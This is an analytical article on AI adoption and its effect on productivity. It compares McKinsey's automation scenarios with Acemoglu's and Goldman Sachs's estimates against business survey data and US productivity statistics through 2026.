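Official statistics show AI use growing fast from a low base. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). In Germany, 37 percent of companies with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26 percent a year earlier (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Finland, 55 percent of enterprises use it, up 17 percentage points in a year (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026).

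The American series needs some care because the survey questions have changed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, recounts that only 3.7 percent of businesses reported using AI in September 2023 and about 10 percent by late 2025. The share then jumped to about 18 percent when the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. Some businesses may answer differently as a result.

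The national share is far below the nearly nine in ten in McKinsey's 2026 survey, partly because most American businesses are tiny. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7 percent over the six latest surveys, by Willison's calculation. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights businesses by number of employees, which raised the share from 18 to 32 percent last winter. Business surveys may also miss AI that employees use on their own. In November 2025, about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

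But a company counts as a user whether it has automated its whole call center or one manager occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot. McKinsey's model is about hours of work automated, for which the evidence is much weaker. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In a Census Bureau survey last winter, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI hadn't changed their number of employees in the past six months, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases.

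This is hard to reconcile with the early scenario. On the fast curve with the illustrative values above, employers would have automated about 18 percent of the automatable work after three years, or roughly 12 percent of all working time. A steeper curve with the same halfway point would give a lower figure, but still several percent. Most firms would notice that in their headcount or their output.

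Adoption could still accelerate, since S-curves start slowly. The executives expect AI to have more effect over the next three years, but not much more by McKinsey's standards. On average, they predict that AI will raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent by early 2029, about a year before machines would be doing half of today's work in McKinsey's early scenario.

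## The productivity growth range and the economists' rival estimates

McKinsey converts the hours in its adoption scenarios into economic growth with one short formula:

*added GDP = automated work, measured in full-time workers × GDP per worker*

It adds the result to 2022 GDP and works out how fast productivity would have to grow each year to reach that total by 2040.

In an imaginary economy of 100 people who each produce $100,000 a year, GDP is $10 million. Machines take over the work of ten people and produce the same $1 million. Those ten people move to other work, where they produce another $1 million, so GDP rises 10 percent to $11 million. If every freed hour goes into new work at today's productivity, each percent of hours automated adds about one percent to output.

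McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add 0.1–0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth compounds to about 1.8–11 percent over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040 (1.001^18 = 1.018 and 1.006^18 = 1.114). All automation together, at 0.5–3.4 points a year, comes to about 9–83 percent. McKinsey did not publish these totals, which are calculated here from its annual rates. Because one percent of work hours is worth one percent of output, the totals for all automation also roughly equal the share of today's work that machines would be doing by 2040, from 9 percent in the late scenario to 83 percent in the early one. Generative AI accounts for only about a fifth of the growth at either end of the range (0.1 / 0.5 and 0.6 / 3.4).

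### Where the freed workers go

In the invented economy, GDP rises only because the ten displaced workers produce something new. Here is what happens if they don't, or if their new jobs are worse.

| The ten displaced workers | GDP | People working | GDP per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All find work at today's productivity | $11.0 million | 100 | $110,000 |
| All find work that is half as productive | $10.5 million | 100 | $105,000 |
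| None find work | $10.0 million | 90 | $111,000 |

In the last row, productivity rises the most even though GDP doesn't grow at all, because fewer people produce the same output. Faster productivity growth can therefore mean more output or fewer jobs, and McKinsey assumes in its formula that it means more output. Productivity would look weak if workers moved into worse jobs, but not if they became unemployed.

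McKinsey also leaves out general equilibrium effects, the changes in wages, prices and employment that follow when a technology spreads. If thousands of former clerks apply for the same jobs, wages for those jobs fall, which gives employers less reason to automate them. If AI makes marketing copy abundant, its price falls, so the extra copy is worth less than the average product the formula assumes. Other effects increase the gains. For example, cheaper production can make it worthwhile to build more factories and offices, which raises output per worker.

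The formula also omits the cost of running and checking AI, which takes people and equipment that could have produced something else. At the costs in McKinsey's 2026 estimate, the net gain from an automated hour would be less than half of what the formula adds. For these reasons, the high end of the growth range is probably too high, since it requires employers to displace the most workers in the shortest time.

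### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known rival estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, expects AI to raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. TFP is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines.

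Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings on individual tasks add up across a competitive economy. If a task accounts for 5 percent of GDP and becomes 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 1 percent (0.05 × 0.20). The theorem holds for small changes, where the effects of people and money moving between tasks are small enough to ignore. For AI, the calculation is:

*TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks*

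To estimate the share of the economy affected, Acemoglu starts with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate what AI could do in 19,265 work tasks. He counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of it. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20 percent of US work. But automating a task may cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues found that automating 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision (software that interprets images) would be profitable within ten years. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy (0.20 × 0.23).

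The cost saving comes from two experiments. ChatGPT made office workers 40 percent faster at short writing tasks, and the customer support tool that McKinsey also cited made agents 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the exposed industries, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535). The TFP gain is then 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent over ten years, a little under 0.07 percent a year.

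Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because both experiments tested work that is easy for AI to learn. When AI drafts a press release, the result is easy to recognize and there are plenty of examples to copy, while diagnosing a patient depends much more on context. Acemoglu classes about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and assumes a labor saving of only 7 percent there, half the saving in the customer support study. This lowers the estimated TFP gain to 0.53 percent.

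GDP rises by more than TFP because businesses invest in response. If the capital stock grows in step with productivity, GDP rises by 0.93–1.16 percent over the decade. With a larger investment boom, GDP rises by 1.4–1.56 percent but the average wage by only 0.8–1.0 percent, so owners of capital get a larger share of income.

The 2024 working paper hardly differs. An early draft put the TFP gain at 0.71 percent instead of 0.66 percent. The online reply *Contra Acemoglu on AI* gives the working paper's annual figure as about 0.06 percent.

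### Comparing like with like

Acemoglu describes these gains as much smaller than McKinsey's, but the McKinsey figures in his paper cover far more than generative AI. One is $17.1–25.6 trillion a year, most of which McKinsey attributes to older AI and analytics. The other is a boost to annual growth of 1.5–3.4 percentage points from all automation technologies. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper also compares Acemoglu's estimate with the $17.1–25.6 trillion figure.

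The 1.5 is also hard to trace. McKinsey's report gives 0.5–3.4 points. Allwork.Space's *McKinsey Report Forecasts Trillions in Global Economic Growth Driven by Generative AI* (2023), published the same month, gives 0.2–3.3, perhaps from an earlier version of the report. Acemoglu applies the range to advanced economies, where high wages should make automation profitable sooner, so 1.5 could be a separate figure for those countries. It could also be a slip, since Acemoglu cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 two sentences earlier. Over 18 years, 0.5 points a year adds 9 percent to output, while 1.5 points adds 31 percent.

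The fairer comparison is with McKinsey's 0.1–0.6 points for generative AI. Acemoglu's TFP figure is just below that range, but his GDP figure is the closest equivalent, because McKinsey's range is for output per worker and Acemoglu's model holds the amount of labor fixed. His GDP gain of 0.93–1.56 percent over ten years is about 0.09–0.16 points a year, which overlaps with the bottom of McKinsey's range.

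| Estimate | What it covers | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, TFP | All recent AI, United States | 0.05–0.07 |
| Acemoglu, GDP | All recent AI, United States | 0.09–0.16 |
| McKinsey, labor productivity | Generative AI, world | 0.1–0.6 |
| McKinsey, labor productivity | All automation, world | 0.5–3.4 |

The two methods also produce similar results from the same inputs. Acemoglu estimates that AI will save 27 percent of the labor in 4.6 percent of the economy, which would free about 1.2 percent of all working time. McKinsey's formula would turn that into 1.2 percent more output, and Acemoglu gets 1.16 percent. The results are close because Acemoglu multiplies by labor's share of costs to get TFP and then divides by almost the same number to get GDP. The disagreement therefore comes from how many hours each expects AI to free, and how soon, rather than from the theorem.

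Most of that is due to the 23 percent figure. If it were profitable to use AI in every exposed task, the same steps would give a GDP gain of about 5 percent over ten years, or 0.5 points a year, close to the top of McKinsey's range for generative AI. Acemoglu admits that extending a computer vision result to all AI is "not an innocuous step". Doing so is probably too pessimistic for language models, because a company often has to build and train a vision system for one particular job, while a language model comes ready-made. The 27 percent saving is also out of date, since it comes from tools several generations old.

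### New tasks and faster research

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity. It could take over tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, or create new tasks and products. His estimate of 0.66 percent covers only the first two.

The usual objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it leaves out new products, which produced the largest gains from earlier technologies. Acemoglu agrees that new products mattered for electricity and the internet, and thinks AI could bring "much bigger gains" if the industry changed direction. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure and partly because he thinks technology companies care more about automation and advertising. Some new products may also do harm. In his illustrative calculation, manipulative uses such as addictive social media add 2 percent to GDP while leaving people worse off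 by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. Estimating the effects of harmful new products but not useful ones seems lopsided, though Acemoglu calls the calculation very speculative.

McKinsey's estimate has the same gap. Its formula assumes that the people AI displaces find new work that is exactly as productive as today's average. If AI leads to valuable new products, both estimates are too low.

Faster research could matter even more, because a better battery or drug keeps producing benefits long after the research ends. Acemoglu left this out too, judging that large advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years. That judgment looks weaker now. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, citing the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics,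 protein research, and the use of AI to write code for AI research. A proof adds nothing to GDP by itself, though, and a new drug still has to go through years of trials. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, find that generative AI has the features of both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an invention that improves how people invent. They expect it to raise productivity but note that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. Much of this gain may therefore take longer than Acemoglu's ten years to appear, even if it turns out to be large.

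### The Goldman Sachs forecast

The investment bank Goldman Sachs was far more optimistic than either of them. In 2023 it forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent, or about $7 trillion, and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. That productivity gain compounds to 16 percent over the decade, while Acemoglu estimated a GDP gain of about 1 percent.

Goldman assumed that AI could eventually take over about a quarter of current work, and that most displaced workers would find jobs only slightly less productive than their old ones. Acemoglu's share, 4.6 percent, is smaller mainly because it excludes tasks that wouldn't be profitable to automate. Both forecasts cover ten years, but Goldman's period begins once companies have widely adopted AI, while Acemoglu's began in 2024. Slow adoption would therefore reduce the gains by 2034 but only delay the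 gains Goldman forecast.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that in March 2026 the bank found no meaningful link across the economy as a whole, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses. This doesn't contradict Goldman's 2023 forecast, since adoption was still far from complete, but it does mean that the forecast of 1.5 points shouldn't be read as a description of the present.

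### What the productivity statistics show

US productivity growth has picked up. According to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), productivity rose by 2.7 percent in 2024, after averaging 1–1.5 percent a year since the early 2000s. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a $400 bet on how fast it will grow this decade, with Brynjolfsson taking the optimistic side. The bet won't settle whether AI is responsible for any growth.

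More recent figures depend on the period measured. The 3.6 percent in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is an annualized rate, the growth over a full year if the quarter's pace continued. Over the whole year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That implies an average annual rate of only about 1.6 percent in the other three quarters, so the third-quarter figure is weak evidence of an AI boom.

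Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup likely reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The timing supports this conclusion. Fewer than one in ten American businesses told the Census Bureau in 2024 that they used AI. If those businesses were of average size, they would have had to raise their productivity by at least 12 percent in a single year to explain the extra 1.2 points of national growth (2.7 minus 1.5). They were probably larger than average, which would make the required gain smaller. But AI use has grown enormously since then, and productivity growth was lower in the latest year than in 2024.

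The Federal Reserve economists still think large and lasting effects are likely. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also places the productivity gains "in the future". He said in November that AI was for now pushing up demand and inflation because companies were spending so much on data centers (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

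Some evidence of an effect has also appeared already. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector, which includes software companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Software companies adopted AI early, so a gain should appear there first, and it could be large enough to matter nationally. If the sector produced 6 percent of output and its productivity grew 5 points a year faster than before (both numbers are invented), that would add 0.3 points to national growth. But the sector also includes companies that sell AI, and booming sales can raise their output per hour even if AI doesn't help their own staff work faster.

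*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, examines AI's effects across industries. In its main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. The results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, which is a serious weakness because the dispute is largely about timing.

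Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms, who reported that AI had made their firms more productive, though the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mostly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that is right, McKinsey and Acemoglu both left out the main source of gains so far, although some of a firm's extra demand probably came from its competitors.

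The evidence against a large effect so far is stronger than the evidence for one, but it isn't enough to show whether Acemoglu's estimate or McKinsey's range for generative AI is closer to the truth. National productivity growth can easily change by a full percentage point from one year to the next, and swings that size would hide a contribution of 0.1 points and might hide one of 0.6. The executives in four countries who expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years were predicting almost 0.5 points a year, near the top of McKinsey's range.

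McKinsey's early scenario for all automation is much easier to test. If machines did half of today's work by 2030, output under the formula would be 50 percent higher than in 2022. Automation would have to add about 5 percentage points a year to growth for eight years, and more in the remaining years if it started slowly. High wages should lead the United States to adopt automation sooner than most countries, but its productivity grew by only 2.1 percent in the latest year from all causes combined.
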